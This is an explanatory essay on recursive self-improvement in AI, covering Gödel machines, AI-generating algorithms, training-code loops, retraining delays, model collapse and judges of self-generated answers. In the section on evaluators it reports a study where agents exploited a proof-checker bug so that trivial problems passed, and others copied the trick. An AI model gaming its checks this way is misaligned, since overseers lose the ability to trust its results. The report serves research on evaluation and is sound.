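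Some proofs of this kind should be easy. Suppose a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a moment to install on a machine that will run for years. The proof only has to show that installing the rewrite is better than not installing it, without calculating the utility of either option.

A new learning rule is much harder to justify, because its value depends on the data the machine will encounter. The axioms may describe the environment probabilistically, but they must be detailed enough for the benefit to follow logically. Nobody has such axioms for the world in which a general AI would work. Under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic also leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine must pass up some rewrites that would help. The Löbian obstacle further limits what a system can prove about a successor that reasons the same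 way.

Even when a proof exists, finding it can take far too long. The initial searcher tries short proof-writing programs first and gives each a share of time that shrinks with its length. If the language has 10 instructions and the shortest program that works is 20 instructions long, its share is about one part in $10^{20}$. Even if that program needs only 1,000 steps to run, the search would take around $10^{23}$ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. The machine could speed up its proof searcher, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof justifying the change.

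Schmidhuber responds to the incompleteness problem by arguing that humans cannot do much with an unprovable improvement either. This is not very convincing, since engineers regularly adopt training methods because they worked in trials. His own earlier "success-story algorithm" also relied on experience. It let a learner modify itself, periodically checked whether reward had come in faster since each change, and undid the changes that failed. A lucky change can pass such a check, but the check is feasible, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine also test their changes instead of proving that they help.

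### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist now at the University of British Columbia, argues in *AI-GAs* (2019) that most AI researchers follow a "manual" path. They invent components of intelligence, such as memory, attention and planning, one at a time and assume that somebody will eventually combine them. Clune doubts that people can find the right version of every component and then debug a machine made of hundreds of them. He proposes an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn as much of the design as possible. It has three "pillars": searching for architectures, searching for learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which the AI trains.

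An architecture search generates different ways to wire a network, trains each one and keeps those that learn best. By 2019 such a search had beaten human designs on ImageNet, a heavily studied test of image recognition.

For learning algorithms, Clune describes two approaches. One keeps gradient descent but searches for starting weights that let a network learn a new task in a few steps. The other trains a recurrent network on many tasks until it can learn through changes in its activity while its weights stay fixed. Clune's group also built networks in which some neurons increase or decrease learning in other parts of the network, so that a new skill doesn't overwrite old ones. He considers generating environments the least understood of the three pillars and probably the hardest.

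Clune's main argument comes from the history of machine learning. Programmers first tried to write whole vision systems by hand. Then they wrote only detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm combine the results. From about 2012, networks learned the detectors too, and they outperformed the earlier systems. Clune expects learned architectures and learning rules to replace hand-designed ones in the same way. He also takes the fact that evolution produced humans as proof that the approach can work, and thinks researchers can identify what made evolution succeed and reproduce it with far less computation. He objects to the label "evolutionary approach" because the outer search could equally well use gradients.

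The vision example only partly supports his conclusion. Testing an image classifier takes a fraction of a second, whereas testing a learning rule takes at least one training run. The networks that replaced hand-written detectors also still learned by a rule that people had written.

Clune continues to promote the programme, including in an April 2026 talk, *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models*. He also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised $650 million. The company describes self-improving AI built with open-ended algorithms as the "fastest path to superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Clune told Schlak that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks that solutions to all the obstacles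 exist and only need refining, and that the field is where image generation was a decade ago.

These forecasts come from a founder with a stake in the outcome. The comparison with images also overlooks that it is much harder to tell whether a change to an AI has made it better at research than to see whether a picture looks real. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that this kind of verification was the real gap.

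Clune considers his route more dangerous than the manual path because it deliberately tries to start a runaway process and gives people less control over the resulting system's values. In his essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he explains that he expects somebody to invent the technology anyway and thinks the benefits are more likely to outweigh the risks.

### Byrnes's objection and the best reply

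In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that people are unlikely to create artificial general intelligence (AGI) through an evolution-like search that does most of the design work and leaves them with no idea why the resulting algorithm learns. He does expect them to use searches to tune designs that people wrote.

Byrnes's central point is that each trial takes a long time. To find out whether a candidate learning algorithm leads to general intelligence, the outer search must let it build an understanding of the world from scratch. Children need years for this. Byrnes guesses that an early AI would need at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. The search would then change the algorithm and start over.

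So few trials cannot supply much information. If each takes a month, running one at a time with a yes-or-no result yields 60 bits in five years. Running 1,000 candidates side by side and keeping only the winner yields about 10 bits a month, or 600 bits over the five years, as much as 75 characters of plain text. A commenter pointed Byrnes to a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that had rediscovered a well-known rule for learning from rewards. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen a formula containing at most 104 bits of information, to fit into what he guessed were thousands of lines of human-written code, and that its designers had made sure the known rule was among the options.

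Byrnes also thinks learning algorithms are the wrong target for automated design. They take a lot of resources to test, and they rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out for themselves, whereas an image classifier is too complicated to design by hand.

Clune argues that an inefficient outer search is acceptable as long as it produces an efficient learner. But if each trial takes months, the search may never produce one. Several commenters gave a better answer, which is that a trial need not last a lifetime. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, can do an unfamiliar task when given a few examples, without any change to its weights. Nobody wrote the procedure it uses; gradient descent found it while training the network to predict the next word. Each word of text provided new information about the error, so the outer search received billions of small signals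 instead of a few dozen large ones.

Byrnes accepts that this is the weakest part of his case. He answers that GPT-3 can work only with a limited amount of text at a time and cannot keep building on what it learns unless training resumes. Training also gives mixed incentives, because the more a model already knows, the less it needs to learn from what it reads. He expects developers to find it easier to leave the outer algorithm running while the system is in use. One commenter thought the slow progress of meta-learning justified only a higher estimate of the computation needed, perhaps $10^{33}$ operations instead of $10^{28}$. Another expected future networks to learn how to update their own weights, which would bring back something like Schmidhuber's design.

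The reply shows that gradient descent can produce a learning procedure that no one designed, but not that this procedure can replace gradient descent for learning that builds up over months, which a self-improving system would need. Byrnes's argument remains strong against any search that yields no information until a run is complete. It is not an argument against recursive self-improvement in general, since he expects people to improve learning algorithms by reading results, forming hypotheses and editing code, and a capable AI might do the same.

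### What this view asks designers to change

Training would have to be able to alter the learning rule, and the system would have to keep the altered rule for its next round of learning. Byrnes's objection suggests that the rule should also get frequent feedback, from many short tasks or from every step of a long one. This works only if rules that help on short tasks also help on long ones, which experiments with learned optimizers can test. Some outermost part of the system will always start out fixed, and Clune accepts that researchers may have to choose the kinds of neurons and the basic structure of the search.

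A better learning rule is of little use once a system has mastered all its tasks, so this approach also needs an endless supply of new ones. Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, provides harder opponents but not different problems. As Clune points out, no amount of self-play at Go will teach a system to write poetry. His group's program POET generates obstacle courses for simulated walking robots. When a robot does well on a course, POET makes a slightly changed copy of the course, for example with a wider gap. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all the current robots nor too easy for any of them, and then starts training the best of them on it. But POET can only vary features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it cannot invent a door or a chess problem.

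A generator that could produce any environment would need a way to separate useful environments from noise. Clune suggests rewarding those in which earlier training helps but the AI still has something to learn. He says that he doesn't know the right measure, and that keeping the tasks relevant to the real world is also an open problem.

The remaining change is to keep an archive of different candidates instead of a single best one. "Quality diversity" algorithms divide candidates by type and keep the best of each, such as the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, heavy one. If a variant of one beats the best candidate of another type, it replaces that candidate, so a design that has stopped improving can be replaced by one that developed under different demands. In the earlier example of two components that had to change sign together, an archive could hold working designs with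 either sign, if separate searches had found them, and no search would have to cross the barrier between them.

Clune argues that such searches also produce designs that are easier to change. Searching for one objective, he says, accumulates quick fixes, as in code that is never refactored. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about evolution. Experiments by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley partly support Clune. They rewarded networks only for behaving in new ways, and got smaller networks whose behavior varied more when the weights were altered. But Clune's own group found that networks from this kind of search did not adapt faster to new tasks.

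## The case that improving the training code is enough

Engineers have made neural networks far better over the past decade without being able to interpret the weights. They edit the training code, run it and measure how well the resulting network performs. Some people think an AI could drive recursive self-improvement by doing the same job, with each cycle producing a successor. It would need the skills of a good machine-learning engineer, but not the insight into its own workings that Yudkowsky wanted for a seed AI.

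Large changes that no one could make to a brain can be easy to make in training code. For example, an engineer or an AI agent can give every layer of a network 80% more neurons by changing one number and training again. The number of connections between two such layers grows by a factor of 3.24 (1.8 × 1.8), and training sets the strength of each one.

The record of human engineers suggests that useful edits are not hard to find. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, cites estimates that the computation needed to match a landmark image classifier from 2012 has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about four of the same chips in five years. Most of the gain came from many small changes, which fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's.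 So the space of training programs has regularities that people can exploit without understanding the weights. These estimates don't show whether AI agents can do this as well as people, or how long the supply of improvements will last.

### Weights as compiled code

Supporters of this view often compare weights with compiled code. Programmers write source code in a language they can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a chip. Hardly anyone reads those instructions. To change the program, programmers edit the source code and compile it again.

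The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this comparison in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. The source code is the dataset plus the network's architecture, and training compiles the data into the finished network. If the network fails on a rare kind of case, developers add labelled examples of it and retrain. If the network is too slow, they can remove half the channels in its layers and retrain, which makes it twice as fast but slightly worse. On this account, an AI that cannot edit its own weights is no worse off than a programmer who cannot edit machine code by hand.

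The comparison breaks down over what the translation guarantees. A compiler preserves what its source specifies. If the source says to multiply two numbers, the compiled program returns 12 for 3 and 4, and any other answer means the compiler has a bug. Training guarantees much less. Suppose the examples show that inputs of 1, 2 and 3 should give outputs of 1, 2 and 3. The rule $f(x) = x$ fits them perfectly, but so does

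$$f(x) = x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3).$$

For an input of 4, the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 10. Both rules fit the examples equally well, so which one a network learns depends on its architecture, the learning rule and sometimes the random starting weights. Karpathy himself warned that networks can "silently fail", for instance by adopting biases in their training data.

An AI that edits training code therefore cannot work out what its successor will do just by reading the code. It has to train the successor and test it. Training code also describes much less of the system than ordinary source code does. A language model's training code, for example, contains no memory-retrieval routine that an AI could rewrite, because the mechanism for retrieving memories develops in the weights, where procedures and knowledge are mixed together. Being able to read the code is enough for an AI to run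 experiments on successors, but it gives the AI little understanding of itself.

### Keeping the conclusion without the seed AI

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger, two of Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answer critics who thought the institute had wasted its time on recursive self-improvement. They write that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's top guess about how advanced AI would arrive, but that the conclusion that mattered was that a sufficiently capable AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind. MIRI was arguing against people who thought AI could not get far beyond human ability, or that growth would continue at its usual pace once AI was doing the research. Soares and Bensinger think recursive self-improvement was a sound argument against both positions and still is, whatever the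 AI is made of.

Soares and Bensinger describe the seed AI design as a reasonable guess for its time. In 2003, no approach to AI, including deep learning, worked very well, so it seemed that researchers would have to understand intelligence to make progress. Anyone who understood it could build a small, clean AI and let it take over the work. Instead, researchers gained little understanding and found fairly brute-force methods that worked anyway. Soares and Bensinger concede that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. They still think it plausible that the first general AI systems could gain a lot from working on their own architecture, but they also think a complicated, messy AI might become dangerous before it improved itself much.

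One commenter disputed this history, saying that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a seed AI itself, so the design was more than a way to make a point about growth. The commenter seems to be right, but the conclusion could still hold even if the original mechanism was wrong. It would need new support, because much of the reason to expect *rapid* improvement was that a seed AI could rewrite its own code directly. Soares and Bensinger cite AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. It shows that AI can pass human ability quickly, but people wrote its learning rule, which never changed, so it is weak evidence about what happens when AI works on learning rules.

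### Three kinds of loop

Genewein and colleagues use human evolution as a model to describe several ways a self-improvement loop could run in trained systems. In one, which they call genetic improvement, an AI improves the code and blueprints for the next generation by writing a better architecture, learning rule or chip design, much as a change in DNA alters what a brain can learn. This process is extremely slow in humans, but AI developers can edit the equivalent instructions in minutes, so genetic improvement may matter far more for AI than it has for people since our species appeared.

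Memetic improvement corresponds to culture. An AI uses computation to produce a proof, a software tool or a set of notes, and later systems reuse the result, either by looking it up or by being trained on it. AlphaZero improved this way while its "genes" stayed fixed. It searched for good moves and then trained its network on what the search had found. In cooperative improvement, specialized agents get more done with the same resources and use what they save to specialize further. Genewein and colleagues doubt that this happens much yet, since today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

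None of the three loops requires an AI to read its own weights. If all of them work, they could also reinforce one another. For example, the memetic loop could produce a better tool for writing training code, which would speed up the genetic loop.

Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know whether such loops would accelerate or stall. They might stall because research tends to get harder as a field matures. The paper cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. By their estimate, the combined effect of better chips, more spending and better algorithms grows about tenfold a year, so a little over a year of growth would be enough to run 18 times as many. Without the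 growth in spending, their figures imply it would take nearly two years. But this covers only the thinking part of research, and artificial researchers also have to run experiments and wait for the results.

### The cost of a successor

Critics of the training-code route point first to the time it takes. A seed AI might test a rewrite in seconds, whereas a leading model takes months to train. Training is also expensive. If a full run cost $100 million, for example, trying 1,000 designs at full size would cost $100 billion. If each generation also needed several times more computation than the last to achieve the same gain, the loop would go only as fast as budgets and data centres could grow. Successors would still get better, but over years, and the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky predicted would be much less likely.

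Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a rough research note that estimates how much delay training would cause. It assumes that AI has fully automated AI research and that progress would accelerate if training took no time. Its median estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, where each doubling halves the computation needed for the same result.

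Training adds a second step to each cycle, and developers must halve the time both steps take to halve the length of the cycle. They can halve training time by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%. In a more explosive scenario, it doubles after two software doublings instead of one.

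A simple simulation in the same note gives longer delays because it assumes that training has not become any faster by the time AI takes over the research. The table shows how many months pass before simulated capability becomes infinite. In reality, some other limit would stop progress first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
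|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Training runs can lengthen a takeoff from a few months to a year or two, but in this model they do not prevent it. This result depends on being able to shorten training by spreading it over enough chips. Scaffold changes and more efficient ways to run the existing weights also avoid the training delay.

This answers the objection about time, but only if the loop's gains are already large enough for it to accelerate. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that they could be, based on how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms. The evidence is imprecise enough that Forethought's figure of five doublings could be as low as two or higher than ten.

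### Diminishing returns to computation

A deeper objection is that extra computation adds less and less intelligence, and that no change to the training code can alter this. Scaling laws seem to support it. These formulas, fitted to training runs of different sizes, show the error in predicting the next word falling as a small power of the computation used. If that power is 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. Critics also draw an analogy with sorting. Any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items, however clever, needs a certain minimum number of comparisons in the worst case. If intelligence is subject to a similar law, a smarter AI would still need a large increase in computation for each further gain.

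One reply is that scaling laws measure the wrong thing. Research takes many steps, and a small drop in the error rate per step can make a large difference to the whole. Suppose a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. At a 2% error rate per step, 13% of projects succeed, and at 1%, 37% do. In real projects, researchers catch many of their mistakes, but the example shows how slow progress on one measure can be fast progress on another. Prediction error averaged over all text can also hide what changed. A slightly lower error might mean that a model has memorized more trivia, or that it has learned to follow a difficult argument that few texts contain. These points weaken the critics' evidence, but they don't support the other side, since a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better research.

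Another reply is that learning algorithms are still far from the best possible. People learn to read and reason from a tiny fraction of the trillions of words that developers use to train language models. Human brains show that far more efficient learning is physically possible, and evolution found it blindly. Some of this efficiency may come from brain structure that evolved over a very long time, so the comparison doesn't show how hard a better algorithm would be to find, or whether it would resemble today's networks. But it does make it unlikely that few improvements remain.

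Such improvements matter even if the sorting analogy is right, because a lower bound on how the required computation grows still allows large one-off reductions. A new learning algorithm that needs only a thousandth of the computation would match about 17 years of chips getting cheaper at the rate Genewein and colleagues report, 1.5 times a year. Several such reductions could take AI well past human ability before the limit became important.

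Software progress also includes getting the same ability from less data, as Forethought points out in its newsletter, so the loop does not depend on an ever larger supply. Data quality is more of a problem. Developers now improve it by drawing on human experts and human-built software, and an AI that had surpassed those sources would have to produce better material itself.

The critics' remaining argument is that redesign from within would come too late to matter, because an AI capable enough to take apart a network with trillions of weights as easily as a programmer reads a ten-line script would already have transformed the world. This may well be right, but it is an argument against seed AI, and people who want to improve the training code can accept it. It may even help them, because AI coding systems learned to program with much the same tools and styles as people, without the special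 sense for code that Yudkowsky thought would come first. If so, AI should get better at AI research at about the same time as at other skilled work. The loop would then begin with small speedups to ordinary engineering, and there might be no single moment when it starts.

### Experiments, small-scale tests and evaluators

For this route to work, AI agents have to run experiments as well as write code. Suppose a project takes 10 days of thinking and programming and 20 days of training runs. Making the thinking and programming 100 times faster shortens the project from 30 days to about 20, and no further speedup in that work can get it below 20. To shorten it further, agents would have to choose more informative experiments or make the runs smaller.

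Smaller runs would also deal with much of the cost objection. If a trial at a thousandth of full size reliably showed which design was best, testing 1,000 designs would cost the same as one full run. But the best small design is not always the best large one. Let $C$ be the computation used, with a small trial as one unit, and suppose two designs have errors of

$$E_A = C^{-0.05} \quad\text{and}\quad E_B = 1.05\,C^{-0.06}.$$

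In the small trial, B's error is 5% higher than A's, so an agent that compared the designs only at that size would reject B. At 1,000 times the size, B's error is about 2% lower. A second trial at ten times the original size would alert the agent to a possible reversal, because B's disadvantage would have shrunk to 2.6%. An agent could therefore test each design at several sizes and project the trend, as long as random variation between runs did not hide such small differences. The projection could still be wrong, since simple scaling laws sometimes fail. Genewein and colleagues want similar laws for the loop itself, which would predict from its early cycles when improvement will level off.

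The loop also needs an evaluator that can tell whether a change made a system better at research. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. An automated test covers the behavior its designers expected, and a strong search can find other behavior that scores well. In one study they describe, agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. In a self-improvement loop, a mistake like this could carry over into the next generation, because developers would be selecting successors that are good at fooling the checker.

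Automatically generated tests might keep up with the agents, but nobody knows how to make a finite set of tests that measures general ability above the human level. The alternative is to judge systems by real scientific progress, which is much harder to fake. But such progress is slow and rare, so each self-improvement cycle would take longer.

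## The case that self-training stalls without outside information or symbolic models

If each model produces the training data for the next, a self-improvement loop doesn't have to wait for scientific results, and the data is cheap and never runs out. Sceptics of self-training object that a model's output contains nothing about the world that the model hadn't already absorbed, and that each round copies its mistakes along with its knowledge. Zenil (2026), a researcher at King's College London, goes further in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* and claims to prove that a system relying increasingly on its own output must degrade.

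Critics made a similar argument long before language models. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines what AI researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief that a machine could learn to improve itself without limit. For half a century, researchers had built learning programs that made progress for a while and then stopped. Lenat's EURISKO and its predecessor AM came closest to the goal, but they also stopped making progress. Critics also argued more generally, in terms similar to the no-free-lunch theorem, that a bias that makes a learner faster also narrows what it can learn.

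Hall thought the history of science answered the objection. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but the scientific community keeps replacing its theories and shows no sign of reaching a ceiling. A machine that worked like one might have no ceiling either. But scientists also run experiments, and the results can refute a theory that everyone believes. His best example is therefore a system that constantly takes in outside information, so it doesn't show whether a system without that information would reach a ceiling.

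### Model collapse

A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to lose variety and drift away from the original data, which researchers call model collapse. A bell curve is a simple illustration because the only numbers to learn are its mean and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. We start with a curve whose variance is 1, draw 100 samples from it and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes those samples most probable. We then draw 100 new samples from the fitted curve, discard the old ones and fit again.

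The fitted variance is slightly too small on average. It measures distances from the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. With $n$ samples,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t .$$

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round, to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds ($0.99^{100}$). Each fit also shifts the mean slightly at random, and nothing corrects these shifts. After 100 rounds, the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from the true mean.

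A few runs that keep much more variance raise that 37% average, and the median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the average at 100%, but it doesn't stop the collapse. The median run still falls to about 36% because the random changes multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that in a similar process, with a mixture of two bell curves, the spread shrinks to zero with probability 1.

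In text, the rarest material disappears first. A word that makes up 0.5% of the original has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100 words. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the sampled frequencies gives it a probability of zero, so the word can never return.

### Keeping the original data

The problem became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues published a study of it in *Nature*. According to Zenil, it showed language models and image generators losing diversity in this way. But much of this early research assumed that each generation's output replaced all the earlier data.

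Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared adding model-written data to the training set with using it to replace the earlier data. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Its successor started from scratch and trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose from one generation to the next, and later models wrote garbled sentences with invented words. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell.

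Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only data generated within the loop. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so original data can help even if a model wrote it, as long as it comes from outside the loop and stays in the training set.

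The same paper mathematically analyzes a chain of linear models. If one round of fitting adds one unit of squared error, 100 rounds of replacement add 100 units. With accumulation, round $i$ adds only about $1/i^2$ units, because its data makes up $1/i$ of the total. The sum stays below 1.65 units however long the chain runs. With a growing but purely synthetic collection, round $i$ adds about $1/i$ units, so the total reaches 5.2 units after 100 rounds and keeps growing without limit.

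Accumulation did not work perfectly in an experiment with images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. More importantly for self-improvement, keeping the error bounded does not make a model better. In the experiment with children's stories, later models stayed about as good at the stories as the first one, and nothing in the loop would have made them better at anything else.

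*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much outside data a loop needs, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome. The bell-curve example supports this. If on average one sample in every 100 comes fresh from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 66% of its original value instead of falling toward zero. With ten in every 100, it settles at about 95%.

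### Zenil's impossibility argument

Zenil models self-training as a sequence of probability distributions. Let $P$ be the true distribution of data, $Q_t$ the model's distribution after round $t$, and $\alpha_t$ the share of new outside data in that round. The next model trains on the mixture

$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t .$$

If $\alpha_t$ stays at some fixed value above zero and the model can represent any distribution, $Q_t$ converges to $P$. With no outside data, finite samples keep missing rare events, so the model's entropy, a measure of its variety, falls. If $\alpha_t$ shrinks toward zero, the pull toward $P$ weakens and random errors make the model's mean wander. Zenil also invokes the data-processing inequality, which implies that once a model has lost some information about $P$, no processing of its own output can recover it.

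The argument depends on $\alpha_t$ going to zero. Zenil considers this part of what autonomy means, since a system that improves itself indefinitely must eventually rely mostly on its own output. He concludes that a self-training loop leads to an "implosion" of diversity rather than the explosion of intelligence that believers in the singularity expect.

Even if outside data shrinks to a vanishing share, the conclusion doesn't follow. Leaving sampling noise aside, each round multiplies the gap between $Q_t$ and $P$ by $1-\alpha_t$. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap is multiplied by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and only 1% of it is left after 99 rounds. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half the gap always remains. Whether the gap closes depends on whether the sum of the shares grows without limit. In the children's-story experiment, too, the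 original data's share fell to a half, a third and a quarter without causing a collapse.

Falling entropy is not always harmful either. If a model goes from answering a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time to always answering it correctly, its entropy on that question falls from 0.88 bits to zero. Losing variety is harmful when the variety reflected real variation in the world, such as the use of rare words, but not when it reflected the model's uncertainty.

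The data-processing inequality is correct, but it only limits what a system can know about the outside world. A system can still work out the consequences of what it already knows. The numbers 37 and 89 already determine their product, 3,293, so long multiplication adds no information in this sense. But a model that works out the product slowly and then trains on the result can answer faster next time. Much of mathematics and programming consists of working out what is already implied.

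Zenil accepts much of this in a later version of the paper. He no longer claims that models always collapse as the share of real data in their training approaches zero. He now makes a weaker but much more defensible claim, warning of "epistemic closure", in which a system's proposals, training targets and evaluations increasingly come from the system itself.

### Code, proofs, games and experiments

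A system can stop using human data and still get outside information. AlphaZero learned from no human games, but the rules of Go determined who had won, however confident the system was in its play. The first version of Zenil's paper already makes an exception for systems whose correct answers are encoded in a formal, executable environment.

Running code works similarly. When a model writes a faster sorting routine and runs it, the computer measures the time and the tests show whether the list came out sorted. The tests may miss a bug, but their results don't depend on the model's own assessment. A proof checker is stricter because it can establish that a proof follows from its axioms, though it can't detect whether somebody has stated the wrong theorem. Experiments provide new facts about the world but require time and equipment.

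The assumption that the outside signal vanishes therefore fails for much of AI research. An agent that edits training code can measure after every run how well the new network predicts text that was not in its training data. The assumption is more plausible for work such as choosing a research direction or judging whether an explanation is sound, where a loop often has to use another model as the judge. Zenil argues that a learned judge can degrade along with the model it judges, and that if a simple fixed rule is used instead, the model will learn to exploit it. These dangers are real, but their severity depends on the quality of the judge.

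### Generating answers and verifying them

Many problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. It allows a model to learn from its own output by producing many answers, keeping those it judges correct and training on them.

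Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's answers are right, and its judge keeps right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. Among the answers it keeps, the fraction $p'$ that are right satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 60% of the answers are right, and the judge keeps 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, about 87% of the training examples will be right. If the judge keeps right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share stays at 60%, however many answers the model produces. A model must judge better than it produces in the sense that it must keep its right answers at a higher rate than its wrong ones. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and then approve it.

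The formula also shows that the judge need not be perfect, although the first version of Zenil's paper requires it to be. But a judge's consistent mistakes build up. Suppose that 60% of the answers are right, 35% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong in a way the judge never notices. The judge keeps 90% of the right answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and all of the unnoticed ones. If each new model reproduces the mix that the judge kept, accuracy climbs to 90% after two rounds. Then it declines, because the unnoticed errors pass slightly more often than right answers do. By round 20 it is 59%, just below where it began. The judge's approval rate rises the whole time, so someone who watched only that rate would miss the decline.

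*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals that self-improvement methods use, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of its own output at the bottom. It found greater improvement where the signal was stronger. Without outside feedback, language models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. In one study of literary translation that the survey describes, revision improved fluency and style much more than faithfulness to the original. The survey compares very different methods and tasks, so it can't isolate the effect of the signal, but the pattern matches the formula's prediction.

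Using a different model as the judge may help only partly. Zenil's later version reports how 26 language models, when predicting simple digit sequences, departed from the best fit that any mixture of simple rules could provide. The typical correlation between these departures was 0.47 for models from the same family and 0.29 for models from different families. The analysis was exploratory and the task narrow, but the results suggest that models share some of their weaknesses.

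Once a model has learned all it can from its judge, $a$ and $b$ become equal on the errors that remain, and progress stops. Recursive self-improvement therefore requires the judge to improve too. The system's judgement might improve as it becomes more capable, or it might design better tests and experiments. Neither happens automatically when a model trains on its own answers.

### Symbolic models as a remedy

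Zenil wants systems to look for the mechanism behind their data instead of only fitting its frequencies. From the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a model that copies frequencies learns that those four numbers occur. The short program "print the even numbers" also predicts 10 and 12, which were never in the sample. In his proposal, the learner chooses the program $p$ that minimizes

$$-\log P(D \mid p) + \lambda K(p),$$

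where the first term measures how badly the program fits the data $D$, $K(p)$ measures the program's complexity, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity counts. To estimate complexity, his method runs huge numbers of tiny programs and counts how often each output appears. Outputs that many short programs produce count as simple.

Such a program could restore rare cases lost in sampling, because they follow from the program. It would also resist drift, because a small random error can change a weight slightly but can't turn one program into a slightly different one. The first version of the paper claims that such a learner could stay accurate even as outside data vanished, if the world follows simple rules.

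Preferring simple programs can give the wrong answer, since the true rule may be one of the more complicated programs that fit the same numbers. The search also quickly becomes impossible as programs get longer. There are about 67 million bit strings of length 26 but about $10^{30}$ of length 100, and trying all of the latter at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A practical system would need something to suggest promising programs, and a trained network is an obvious candidate.

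An experiment in the later version counts against the stronger claim. Zenil used 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones, and gave a program-searching learner the first eight digits of each sequence. The learner added evidence from one of three sources over 14 rounds, then had to predict 64 further digits.

| Source of new evidence | Digits predicted correctly | Rules recovered |
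|---|---|---|
| The learner's own predictions | 54% | 1 of 48 |
| True digits at random positions | 99% | 42 of 48 |
| True digits where its candidate programs disagreed most | 100% | 48 of 48 |

Guessing would score about 50%. All three loops searched for explicit programs and fit all the evidence they had accepted, but the one that learned from its own predictions barely improved, so outside information made the difference. The programs still helped the learner choose better questions, which cut the average time to find a rule from about seven rounds to five.

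In another test, program search also predicted sequences better than a small neural network did. The test was unfair to the network, which had to learn from 16 digits alone, while the search covered a list of 11,250 rules that included the right one.

Zenil now says that the symbolic part need not look like classical symbolic AI or be separate from a neural network. A network would qualify if it built an executable model, derived predictions from it, tested them against independent evidence and kept what passed. Coding agents already do something like this when they write a simulation and compare it with measurements. On this reading, gradient-trained networks can take part in recursive self-improvement, but only if their designers supply tests that the system cannot change in its own favour without being noticed.

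### The introspection threshold

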